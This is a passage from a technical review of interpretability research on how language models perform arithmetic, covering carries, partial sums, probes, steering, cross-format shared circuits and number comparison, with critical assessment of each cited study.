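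In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) looked for partial sums in Pythia-12B's internal vectors on prompts with a solved example, such as "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =". They applied the model's output matrix to the vectors at every layer and position and checked whether the top prediction was a partial sum from the example, here 4 (1 + 3) or 7 (3 + 4). Both kinds of partial sum appeared mainly at the two "=" signs in late layers, and in at most about a fifth to a quarter of prompts.

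Polyakov and colleagues conclude that the model does not use these partial sums to solve the new problem. Their patching experiments suggest that information from the example reaches the final "=" in the middle layers, before the partial sums appear. The example seems to help mainly by showing the format. On problems that Pythia-12B could solve only with the example, replacing the example's result with a wrong number reduced accuracy from 100 to 37 percent, and writing the correct result as a word ("eight") reduced it to 31 percent.

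This experiment does not show whether the model computes 6+6 on the way to 6+6+3, because it tracked only the partial sums of the example. Polyakov and colleagues also only read out the partial sums and did not change them, so there is no causal test of their effect. Some of these partial sums may not be intermediate steps. Pythia-12B gets only 40 percent of problems in the bare form "x + y + z =" right, so a top prediction of 4 for 1+3+4 in a late layer could be a wrong answer in which the model has left out a number.

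### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models writing one digit at a time anticipate carries by looking only at the next column. They trained linear probes to predict each digit of a three-digit sum from the last token's vector, before the model wrote the first digit. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the probes recovered the hundreds digit well, the tens digit less well, and the units digit less than 24 percent of the time at every layer. In Llama-3-8B, which writes all three digits as one token, the probes recovered all three.

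The proposed rule can be stated exactly. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column and k the number of operands. That column may itself receive a carry of anything from 0 to

c_max = ⌊9k/10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The rule considers the two extremes,

⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + c_max)/10⌋

If they agree, that is the predicted carry. If they differ, the rule picks one of them at random.

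For 147+293, the tens digits add up to 13. With two operands c_max is 1, so the column's total is 13 or 14, and the carry is 1 either way. The first digit is therefore 1+2+1 = 4, which matches the correct sum, 440. For 147+255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the total is 9 or 10 and the carry could be 0 or 1. The units digits add up to 12, so they carry 1 into the tens, which then carry 1 into the hundreds, and the correct sum is 402. The rule doesn't use the units digits, so it would give 3 as the first digit half the time.

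When two numbers are added, a column can have any of 19 sums, from 0 to 18, and only 9 is ambiguous. Baeumel and colleagues therefore calculate an expected accuracy of (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4 percent for the first digit. Gemma-7B reached 97.1 percent and Mistral-7B 94.6 percent. But the calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely. For random digits, the expected accuracy is about 95 percent.

A later version of *The Lookahead Limitation* reports how often three models got the first digit right, with 100 problems of each kind:

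| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry into the tens only | 236+125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Tens produce a carry | 252+163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, units carry | 246+155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256+142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors occur where the rule predicts but are less frequent than it implies. A model that used only the fact that the tens add up to 9 could not distinguish the last two kinds of sum, so its accuracies on the two would total about 100 percent however it chose its answers. The actual totals are 148, 143 and 174 percent, so all three models must get some information from the units column, though they rely mainly on the tens. Gemma-2-9B's overall accuracy of 98.8 percent on first digits is also higher than the rule allows.

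The rule fails more often as the number of operands grows. With four, the carry into a column can be as high as 3, so any column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 is ambiguous. In 186+261+198+256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28, which gives a carry of 2 or 3 depending on the units. Baeumel and colleagues predict that accuracy on the first digit falls to 87.8 percent for four operands and 55.5 percent for ten. The measured accuracy of the Mistral and Gemma models follows the predictions closely until about eight operands, then drops below them, perhaps because such long sums are rare in training text.

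They describe the curve as an upper limit for a model with this lookahead, but a model could beat it by making better guesses. Four random units digits add up to at least 10 about 93 percent of the time. If the tens digits add up to 19, a model that always assumed a carry from the units would therefore usually be right, whereas the rule chooses between a carry and no carry at random, with equal odds.

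Baeumel and colleagues also argue that the limit applies regardless of tokenization. Llama-3-8B got every sum in the last two rows of the table right, so the limit does not hold within a single answer token. They therefore tested Llama models on six-digit sums, where the first answer token depends on a carry from the second. In 111382+111634, the hundreds digits add up to 9 and pass on a carry from the tens. Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right in 48 percent of such sums, and in 67 percent of sums where the hundreds digits produced the carry themselves. It was right in only 79 percent of sums without any carries, so limited lookahead can't be the only cause of its errors.

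The later version adds a causal test in Gemma-2-9B. It repeats the swap of tens neurons from 347+482=829 into 347+231=578, which had failed to change the carry in Llama 3 8B. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original first digit fell by 50 percentage points and that of the next higher digit rose by 49. In Gemma-2-9B, these neurons are active when the model predicts the hundreds digit, so they can supply the information needed for the carry. The swap does not show whether they supply the carry itself or the tens digits' sum, from which later layers compute the carry.

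### A carry as a matter of degree

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that models estimate the carry on a continuous scale and then round it down. They studied Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, they define the carry potential as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. This is the same as adding 0.23, 0.92 and 0.36, the parts of the three numbers to the right of the hundreds. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1.

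Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of σ. The carry is wrong if the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number in either direction. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of an error is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Suppose σ is 0.05 and Φ is 0.95. The estimate has to be too high by only one standard deviation to reach 1, and Q(1) is about 0.16, so the model adds a false carry 16 percent of the time. At Φ = 1.5 the nearest whole number is ten standard deviations away, and errors should almost never happen. The predicted error rate is therefore high near every whole number and close to zero in between.

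Qwen3-4B's errors follow this pattern. The best fit has σ = 0.05 and accounts for 80 percent of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. These errors made up 93 percent of the wrong digits at the position studied most closely. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT showed the same pattern with slightly poorer fits. In Qwen3-4B, σ rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. If each number contributed independent noise, going from three to five numbers would raise σ by only about 30 percent, so something else must make longer sums harder.

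The noise model and the lookahead rule mostly predict that the same sums are hard. Both predict that 147+255, where the carry passes through a 9, is harder than 147+293. The carry potential for the hundreds digit is 1.02 in the first sum and 1.40 in the second. The predictions differ for sums such as 163+240=403. The tens digits add up to 10, so a carry is certain under the lookahead rule. But the potential is only 1.03, and with σ = 0.05 the noise model predicts an error 27 percent of the time. Comparing accuracy on sums like these would be a simple way to decide between the two accounts.

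The noise model also fits the idea that models estimate the size of a sum without a separate carry, since the carry potential is the size of everything to the right of the current column. This could help explain why researchers have had little success swapping a carry that is either 0 or 1.

### Does steering move the carry?

Wen and colleagues also mapped the final-layer vectors from which Qwen3-4B predicts each digit. The vectors form ten clusters, one for each possible digit from 0 to 9, and within each cluster they separate by the carry that the column receives. Vectors with the same raw sum form a path through neighboring clusters. If the raw sum ends in 3, for example, the path runs from 3 (no carry) through 4 (a carry of 1) to 5 (a carry of 2). The vectors that produce off-by-one errors lie mostly between two clusters on such a path.

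To test whether position along the path determines the digit, they steered from the average vector for "4 with a carry of 1" toward the average vector for "5 with a carry of 2". The table gives their four examples and the push that changed the output in each.

| Output before steering | Carry potential | Push needed | Output after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 1.62 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 4 (wrong) | 2.00 | 0.3 | 5 |
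| 5 (wrong) | 1.96 | −0.1 | 4 |
| 5 (correct) | 2.36 | −0.5 | 4 |

The two wrong answers needed smaller pushes, as the noise model predicts for potentials close to 2. Wen and colleagues conclude that a continuous, carry-like direction controls the model's decision.

The experiment can't separate the carry from the output digit, because the two averages differ in both. At the final layer, only a rescaling step and the output matrix remain, so any direction that points from "4" to "5" will raise the score of 5, even if it is unrelated to carrying. Smaller pushes are enough when the model narrowly prefers a wrong digit, because the scores of the two digits are already close.

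A better test would apply the same direction to a vector that is about to produce a 7. If the direction adds a carry, the answer should become 8, but if it only favors the digit 5, the answer should move toward 5. The test should also steer at an earlier layer, such as layer 24 of 36, where probes for the raw sum and the carry potential improve sharply, so that later layers could still use the changed carry.

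### Correcting digits from the model's own activations

Wen and colleagues used the same final-layer vectors to correct Qwen3-4B's answers. One probe predicted the last digit of the column's raw sum, and another predicted the carry potential. If no carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential could explain the model's digit, a program replaced that digit with the one the probes implied. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 percent and the share of fully correct answers from 28 to 32 percent. It fixed 30 percent of the wrong digits and left 98 percent of the correct ones unchanged.

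The carry was the weaker of the two signals. In a version without the 0.1 margin, the two probes together got 86.7 percent of digits right. Giving the program the true carry raised this to 96.0 percent, while giving it the true raw sum raised it only to 90.5 percent. This supports the view that Qwen3-4B usually adds the column correctly and makes its errors in the carry.

In the correction that Wen and colleagues call a causal validation of their account, probes read the vector and a program does the final addition. This never changes the model's activations, so the result has the same limits as other evidence from probes. A single probe trained to predict the correct digit did almost as well, at 89.1 percent, without using the carry potential.

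### When the model writes out its steps

A model that writes out its working can write a partial sum as text and read it back. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) investigated when the partial result first appears in the activations. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which adds 1, 2 and 3 with B as a partial sum. Three solved examples showed the models how to copy the equations, write "B = 5", substitute it to get "A = 1 + 5" and finish with "A = 6". The models solved nearly all the problems this way.

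The researchers trained a linear probe at every token position and layer to predict the value of A or B. They kept the training and test expressions separate so that a probe could not memorize that 2+3 is 5. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes at positions before the model began writing were right 50.5 percent of the time for B and 17.9 percent for A. Several other models had almost exactly the same figure for A, which suggests that those probes were only predicting the most common value.

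Probes could first decode the value of B with more than 90 percent accuracy just before the model wrote the 5, and the value of A just before it wrote the final 6. This held for all nine models, which ranged from 3 to 34 billion parameters. When a problem included an equation that the answer did not depend on, such as C = 4 + 5, no probe recovered C more than 44 percent of the time.

Kudo and colleagues then patched activations from one problem into another while keeping the written text fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the activations at "B = 2 + 3" in the written steps changed the 5 that followed, but patching them at the same equation in the original question had almost no effect. Patching the written steps could also change the final answer, while patching the question rarely did. Each step depended mostly on the most recent appearance of the values it needed. Models outside the Qwen family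 relied slightly more on the question.

The task's format encourages this result. The model has to copy each equation before solving it, so the copy is closer than the original when it needs 2+3. It also has little need to work out B while reading the question, because the examples show that it can do so later. Kudo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that need several steps, and note that a model may work out the answer to an easier question before it starts writing. The sums also have single-digit results, so they do not test whether a written carry, which Dalton mostly failed to swap, works the same way.

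## What is shared across numerals, words, languages, images and operations

A person can add 27 and 35 whether the numbers are written as numerals, spelled out as words or shown in a photograph. A language model might use one mechanism for all of these formats or a separate one for each. Two formats can share components, meaning that the same neurons matter for both. They can share directions, meaning that the answer 62 is represented in the same part of the residual stream for both. Or they can share only geometry, meaning that the numbers keep the same distances from one another but the whole arrangement is rotated.

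Researchers test whether two formats share components by comparing the neurons important to each, and whether they share directions by moving an activation from one format into the other. If the move works only after one fixed rotation, the formats share a geometry but use different directions.

### Numerals and number words

Models are much worse at arithmetic written in words than in numerals. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each problem had two or three terms of two or three digits each and followed one solved example in the same format.

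To find the important neurons, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching every neuron separately. They ran each problem and a copy with its signs flipped, such as 44+22 and 44−22, and scored each MLP neuron at the last token as

attribution = (activation on 44+22 − activation on 44−22) × slope

The slope measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's activation during the run on 44−22 shifts the model's preference toward its answer to 44+22. The score uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it also works in formats where the model usually fails. For each format, de Varda and colleagues kept the top 1 percent of neurons by score. They measured the overlap between two formats' sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one.

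| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the numeral neurons | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the numeral neurons also belong to the English set, compared with about 1 percent for two random sets. About an eighth of the numeral neurons belong to the Italian set. The formats therefore share some components, and models with more overlap tend to be more accurate.

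The same relationship holds for individual problems. The model almost always got a problem in words wrong when the numeral neurons contributed little to it, and was right more often, though not reliably, when they contributed more. de Varda and colleagues checked this with real patches, copying the numeral neurons' activations from the original problem into the run with flipped signs. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the patch restored more of the original preference on problems the model solved than on problems it got wrong, and the difference was significant in 32.

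The rest of the mechanism may still be shared despite the low overlap. A neuron that treats 44+22 and 44−22 alike gets a score of zero, even if both calculations depend on it. The model's answers were also mostly correct in numerals and mostly wrong in words, so failure rather than format may explain some of the difference. A further test on Llama-3.1-8B supports this concern. Neurons selected on numeral problems the model had solved predicted its success in words, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38, while neurons selected on problems it had failed barely did.

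The output format may matter too. The model presumably answers in words after a solved example in words, and a neuron that promotes the token "66" need not promote "sixty".

### Word problems and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* avoids the last two problems by keeping the numerals and changing only the text around them. Three Llama models received the same calculations as bare expressions, Python code and short word problems, always with a single numeral token as the answer. Format still affected accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 75 percent of multiplications right as bare expressions, 97 percent in Python and 65 percent as word problems.

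One study ranked the MLP neurons from layer 16 on separately for each format, using only problems that the model had solved. The three rankings agreed best on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less as the lists grew longer, which suggests that the formats share a small set of neurons and that others are more specialized. Replacing the shared neurons' activations with their averages impaired arithmetic in every format, while replacing those of random neurons had little effect. When the shared neurons were left intact and the others were averaged, the model kept most of its performance on addition and subtraction. The attention heads and earlier layers worked normally throughout, so these experiments don't show whether different formats also use the same heads to deliver the operands.

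The researchers then looked for calculations that the model solved in one format but failed in another. They copied the common neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

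They conclude that failures come from the wrong activations in a common set of neurons, rather than from using different neurons. The experiment supports part of this. Activations from a word problem work in a bare expression, so the neurons must affect the answer in much the same way in both. But the successful run used the same operands, and by these layers its neurons already promote the right answer. Copying their activations would therefore correct the output even if the failure began earlier, for example because an operand never reached the last token. An operand failing to arrive is plausible, because Mamidanna and colleagues' two layers of transfer were enough for a plain sum in Llama-3-8B but not for a word problem or a line of code.

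What the neurons do also varies more across formats than which neurons are used. The researchers sorted the shared neurons by the kinds of rule they match, such as a range or a remainder, separately for each format. In Llama-3-8B, 54 percent of the addition neurons matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31 percent. Requiring an exact match is strict, because one neuron can fit several rules. Between any two formats, about three quarters of the kinds assigned to a neuron were the same.

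### Arithmetic and grammar

Components that several arithmetic formats use could simply be components that the model uses for all text. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared arithmetic with grammar in five models. They selected connections between heads and MLPs instead of neurons, and tested whether the connections selected for one task could support another. To do this, they kept those connections intact and replaced the signals on all others with signals from an altered prompt. The score was

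faithfulness = (m_patched − m_altered) / (m_original − m_altered)

where m is the model's preference for the right answer. A score of 1 means that the kept connections were enough to reproduce the original preference, and 0 means that they did no better than the altered prompt.

The connections for solving "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" overlapped more than those for most other pairs of tasks, and they transferred to other tasks in similar ways. The connections for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" without solving it were different. The connections therefore seem to depend more on what the model has to do with an expression than on how the expression is written.

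Connections selected for arithmetic mostly failed on grammatical tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and those selected for grammatical tasks mostly failed on arithmetic. Connections selected for finding the part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first did not work for finding the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence, or vice versa, even though the two tasks have similar structures.

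The separation is partial. In Llama-3.1-8B, the connections selected for spelling out an expression also worked reasonably well for solving it. This may be because Kisako and colleagues kept a fixed 2.5 percent of connections for every task, which is probably more than spelling needs. They also warn that low overlap is weak evidence of independence, since a few shared connections can account for much of the performance on both tasks.

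### Sums inside questions about months

Feucht and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for common directions. Llama-3.1-8B does not seem to find "six months after August" by moving six steps around a circle, though it could in principle, since it represents the months on a circle at the month's own token. It answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55 percent when the count passed December, even though the step from December to January is like any other on a circle. The answer can already be swapped at layer 18, but its circular arrangement appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25.

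To test whether the model instead adds 6 and 8, they took the layer 18 vector at the last token of "six months after August" and patched it into an ordinary sum, replacing only the part inside the subspaces that DAS had found for the answers to the two tasks. The model then tended to answer 14, the sum before conversion to February. Questions with the answer March gave 3 or 15, depending on the number of months added. DAS had learned each subspace from one task alone, so its training did not encourage this transfer.

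Sometimes the model answered 114 instead of 14. If both answers count as successes, the patch worked in more than 60 percent of cases, and it never made a month more likely. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds in questions about months. The Fourier features offer a more specific explanation, because 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle, as are 62 and 162.

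Patching also produced the correct sum for 63 percent of the months questions that the model had answered incorrectly. For example, the sum for twenty months after October is 30, because October is month 10. In those cases the model could add but apparently failed to convert the sum into a month. How it makes this conversion is unknown.

The reverse patch also works. Moving the last token of "6+8=" into a months question makes the model answer February, at a rate close to its normal accuracy. For weekdays and hours, patches from sums give the expected answer at least 40 percent of the time.

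Weekdays fit the account less well. Patches from weekday questions into sums gave numbers 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But when Feucht and colleagues steered the Fourier features directly, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

Steering gives separate evidence for months and hours. Feucht and colleagues fitted the Fourier directions on plain sums, then used them to change the model's answers to calendar questions. In "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting the directions to 6 should change the answer to June, and such changes generally worked. The same few neurons also matter in all four tasks, and those for months and weekdays are a subset of the 28 addition neurons. Sums and calendar questions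 therefore share both components and directions in this model. Feucht and colleagues did not test other models or questions that count backward, such as "four months before July".

### Text and images

Number vectors can also have a similar geometry across topics while varying along different directions. Hu and colleagues compared the vectors for 1 to 9 across sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other topics. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions for one topic usually accounted for less than 20 percent of the variation in another. After a linear mapping, however, the correlations were typically 0.80 to 0.90. With nine numbers and only a few sentences for each, a flexible mapping can produce high correlations by chance. A stricter comparison, which allowed only shifting, rotation and uniform scaling, left an average mismatch of about 0.01, compared with at least 0.08 when they shuffled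 the numbers. Neither comparison shows that the model uses this geometry.

Juan and colleagues tested its use by intervention in Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts both text and images. They gave the model additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, either as text or as a picture of the same expression. For each of the four combinations, they used DAS to learn a 22-dimensional subspace for the answer at the last token, after layer 43 of 48. They then used the subspace from one combination to swap answers in another, and measured

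recovery = (IIA_reused − IIA_random) / (IIA_own − IIA_random)

Here IIA_own is the score of the subspace learned on the destination, and IIA_random is the score of a random subspace. Recovery is 1 if the borrowed subspace works as well as the destination's own.

Recovery between text and images averaged 53 percent for the same operation. Juan and colleagues then fitted a rotation that converts one format's encoding of a change in the answer into the other's. They also tried adding a single scaling factor. The table gives the recovery on expressions they had not used for fitting.

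| Transfer | Direct reuse | Rotation | Rotation and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image, addition | 30% | 53% | 79% |
| Text to image, subtraction | 53% | 81% | 98% |
| Image to text, addition | 60% | 70% | 95% |
| Image to text, subtraction | 69% | 83% | 93% |
| Average | 53.2% | 71.8% | 91.4% |

Random rotations recovered almost nothing, while an unrestricted linear mapping recovered 96 percent. A rotation and one scaling factor therefore describe nearly all of the usable relationship between the formats.

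The rise from 53 to 91 percent overstates what the rotation adds, because the two tests use different subspaces. Direct reuse applies the text subspace to image activations. The rotated version takes a change in the text activations and applies it through the subspace learned on images, so it already has the right directions. The 91 percent result shows that a change measured in text, once converted, has almost the same effect as one measured in images, but it does not show that rotation repairs a failed subspace.

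A change in the answer shifts the activations less for images than for text. The fitted scaling factor is about 0.65 from text to image and 1.28 from image to text. If both factors were exact, the second would be 1/0.65, or about 1.54. An imperfect fit shrinks both factors, and after correcting for this, the shift for images is about 0.7 times the shift for text.

### Addition and subtraction

Changing the operation matters less than changing from text to images. Within one format, a subspace learned on addition or subtraction recovered an average of 77 percent of the effect on the other operation without any rotation. When both the format and the operation changed, a fitted rotation and scaling recovered 81 percent. Juan and colleagues also combined the mapping for the format with the mapping for the operation, without fitting the combination directly, and recovered 80 percent.

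These subspaces hold the answer shortly before the model writes it. The model could compute 17+35 and 91−39 by different methods and still encode the result, 52, in the same way. Shared directions for the answer are therefore compatible with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that many important neurons matter for only some operations.

Multiplication shares less with addition and subtraction. In Gemma4-12B-it, probes could detect a product's rough size in layers where they could not yet identify its exact value, and swapping the final product worked less well than swapping a sum or difference. The directions that controlled the product also changed more from layer to layer.

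### The digit that comes next

Two answers could look alike across formats only because the model is about to write the same digit. To test this, Juan and colleagues split each 22-dimensional subspace in two. Nine directions contain all of its overlap with the output weights that distinguish the ten digits. The other 13 are at right angles to those weights, so changing them cannot directly alter the digit scores. These 13 directions still carry information about the whole number. After aligning them between formats, the researchers could pick the right answer out of 20 unseen values 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for random directions that also cannot directly alter the digit scores.

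Swapping the hidden directions alone rarely changed the whole answer, and Juan and colleagues suspected that these directions take effect one step later, when the model writes the second digit. In a prompt such as "17+14=", they set the nine output directions to their values for 52 and the 13 hidden directions to their values for 57, two numbers that share the first digit but not the second. The model wrote the number from the hidden directions, here 57, in 69 percent of cases and the number from the output directions in only 4 percent. When both sets of directions came from 52, it wrote 52 in 80 percent of cases.

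In separate trials, the researchers supplied the first digit and recorded the model's prediction for the second. The units digit from the hidden directions was the top prediction in 77.6 percent of cases. The effect appeared mainly at layer 45 of the next step, after attention had read from the edited position. The units digit is therefore already present at the last token of the prompt, and the model retrieves it after writing the tens digit, so it does not have to recalculate it from the operands. Juan and colleagues report the same delayed effect in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

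The swaps don't establish the paper's interpretation of the hidden directions as a memory that holds the complete answer while the model writes it. With two-digit answers, the only digit left to remember is the next one, so the swaps are equally consistent with planning one digit ahead and planning the whole number. The 75.5 percent retrieval rate does suggest that the hidden directions also vary with the tens digit, because the units digit alone would identify the right value only about half the time. However, being able to decode this information doesn't show that later steps use it.

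Three-digit answers would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the output directions are set for 523 and the hidden ones for 527. The model should write 523 if it stores only the next digit, since both numbers have 2 in the tens place, and 527 if it stores the whole number.

The hidden directions also have the same geometry whether the model calculates a number or only repeats one, such as 43. They therefore seem to hold the number the model is about to write, wherever it came from.

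### Numbers as strings of digits

Digits like 911 can stand for a quantity or for a label such as a telephone number. To test to what extent models distinguish the two, *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* had six models from 2024 rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, first plain and then wrapped in "int()" or "str()", which mark integers and strings in Python. The ratings follow both logarithmic distance and edit distance (the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other). The table gives the average share of the variation in the ratings that each measure explains.

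| Prompt | Numerical distance | Edit distance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| int() | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| str() | 41% | 31% | 62% |

The labels shift the ratings in the expected direction, but neither label removes the influence of the other distance measure. In Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes could recover both numerical distance and edit distance from the last token. The probe for numerical distance also correlated with edit distance, at 0.39, which the researchers see as a sign that the two representations are mixed. Some correlation is unavoidable because numbers that are close in value often share digits.

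The mixture can lead to wrong decisions. In one task, a model had to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791 parts per million of a compound when the target was 785. 791 is much closer in value, but 685 differs from the target in only one digit. Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly in 37 percent of such problems and in 47 percent with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o did so in less than 1 percent of either.

The researchers attribute these errors to treating numbers as strings, but periodic features could also produce them. The wrong option always had a first digit one lower than the target's, so for three-digit numbers it was 100 too low. Like 14 and 114, the numbers 685 and 785 are at the same point on every circle whose period divides 100. A model that relied too heavily on the circles and too little on overall size would represent them as very similar, even if it represented neither as a string. Offering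 78 as the wrong option would help distinguish the explanations, because it is one deletion away from 785 but at a different point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

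## How models compare two numbers

Deciding whether 27 or 35 is larger takes less information than adding them. The right answer is already in the prompt, and a rough estimate of each number's size is usually enough to choose it. A model could therefore compare numbers using only the part of its encoding that tracks size, even if the encoding also includes digit circles or a helix.

### Later years in GPT-2

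Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. They scored the model by subtracting the total probability of the other two-digit endings from that of the endings above the start year. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 percent, where 100 would be perfect.

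To find the responsible components, they patched one connection at a time, such as the one from a single MLP to the output, using a sentence whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally favors years after 1732 then favors years after 1701, which makes wrong answers like 1715 more likely. The search identified seven attention heads and the MLPs in the last four of the 12 layers. The score was still 72.7 percent when only the connections among these components carried the real start year, but it fell to −36.6 percent when only those connections carried 01.

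The attention heads copy the start year to the last token, and the MLPs raise the scores of later years. No single neuron can do this for every start year, because its output vector always favors the same years and the input changes only how strongly it favors them. In one MLP, the ten most important neurons together produce a rough cutoff at the start year. GPT-2 also uses these components when the correct year is earlier, so it still predicts a later year after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17".

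The vectors that enter these MLPs are ordered by start year, which suggests that they represent the year's size. But removing the directions that showed this order barely changed the score, and removing all linearly decodable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered it only to 64.7 percent. Hanna and colleagues write that their experiments "struggle to prove this causally". The MLPs may read the year in a nonlinear form, or they may use a table of which years come after which.

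### A price between two bounds

Wu and colleagues tested Boundless DAS with a price experiment, in which they looked for the result of a comparison rather than the numbers themselves. Their model was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. The table shows the four algorithms they considered, all of which would solve the task perfectly.

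| Algorithm | Variable swapped | Best IIA | IIA of a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound, then the upper | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Check both bounds and combine the results | The results of both checks | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Compare the price's distance from the midpoint with half the range | The midpoint | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Treat the range as a unit | The pair of bounds | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

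Swapping the first variable can produce an answer that neither prompt has on its own. Suppose the base price is 1.00 with bounds of 1.30 and 8.55, and the source price is 9.50 with bounds of 2.00 and 7.00. The correct answer to both prompts is no. But the source price is above its lower bound and the base price is below its upper bound, so combining these two checks gives yes.

Wu and colleagues trained the subspace for the lower-bound check with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49, but it also reached an IIA of 0.95 with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51, so it seems to hold the outcome of the check rather than the particular prices. The outcome was easiest to swap a token or two after the price around layer 10, and at the last token in later layers.

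The low scores for the other two algorithms are weaker evidence because the search began at the first digit of the price, and the midpoint and the pair of bounds depend only on earlier text. If Alpaca computed either one at the earlier tokens and read it from there, swaps at the later tokens would fail. The experiment also doesn't show how Alpaca computes the outcome of a check from two prices.

### Moving a number along a line

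In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues tested whether changing a number's apparent size changes the result of a comparison. They asked questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", which require the model to recall the numbers. They could predict birth years, death years and the latitudes of places fairly well from just five directions in the vectors at the two names. They then shifted the vector at the second name along the most important direction.

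In Llama-3-8B, this intervention changed more answers about birth and death years than pushing along a random direction, but only in the first half of the layers. The difference was smaller for latitude, where the model was right only 56 percent of the time even with the best prompt. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results for birth years. The score counted any change between yes and no, so it does not show that a later birth year moved the answer in the right direction.

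### How Qwen2.5-7B finds the larger number

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) traces how a model compares two numbers, from input to answer. The prompt gives one solved example, then asks for the maximum of two numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. Each digit is a separate token, so the full number is first available at its last digit.

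At the first number's last digit, the vectors for different numbers lie along a curve. Yet DAS found a single direction at layer 13 that controls the comparison, and the position along it rises with the number. In the next layer, one attention head, which attends to the first number whatever its value, copies this size information to the second number's token. The vector there then contains

x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

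where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, f₁ and f₂ convert them into positions, and v₁ and v₂ are directions that together span a plane. The directions have to differ. If both sizes were added along the same line in the same way, 60 and 10 would give the same total as 10 and 60, and the model could not tell which number came first. In Qwen, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular, and a straight line across the plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is.

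MLP neurons make this separation in two stages. In layer 14, some neurons respond only to certain ranges of the numbers, and others compare the numbers only within such a range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results to compare the numbers over the whole range, responding one way when the second number is larger and the opposite way when it is not. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 important neurons, six in each layer. Holding these neurons at their unpatched values made patches to the plane much less effective.

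### The position of the larger number

The patches also indicate that the model stores which number is larger, rather than the larger number itself. In an example from the study, the source prompt has the numbers 60 and 10, and the base prompt has 3 and 10. Without a patch, the model outputs 10 for the base prompt. With a patch at the first number, it outputs 3. If the patch had transferred the larger number itself, the output would have been 60.

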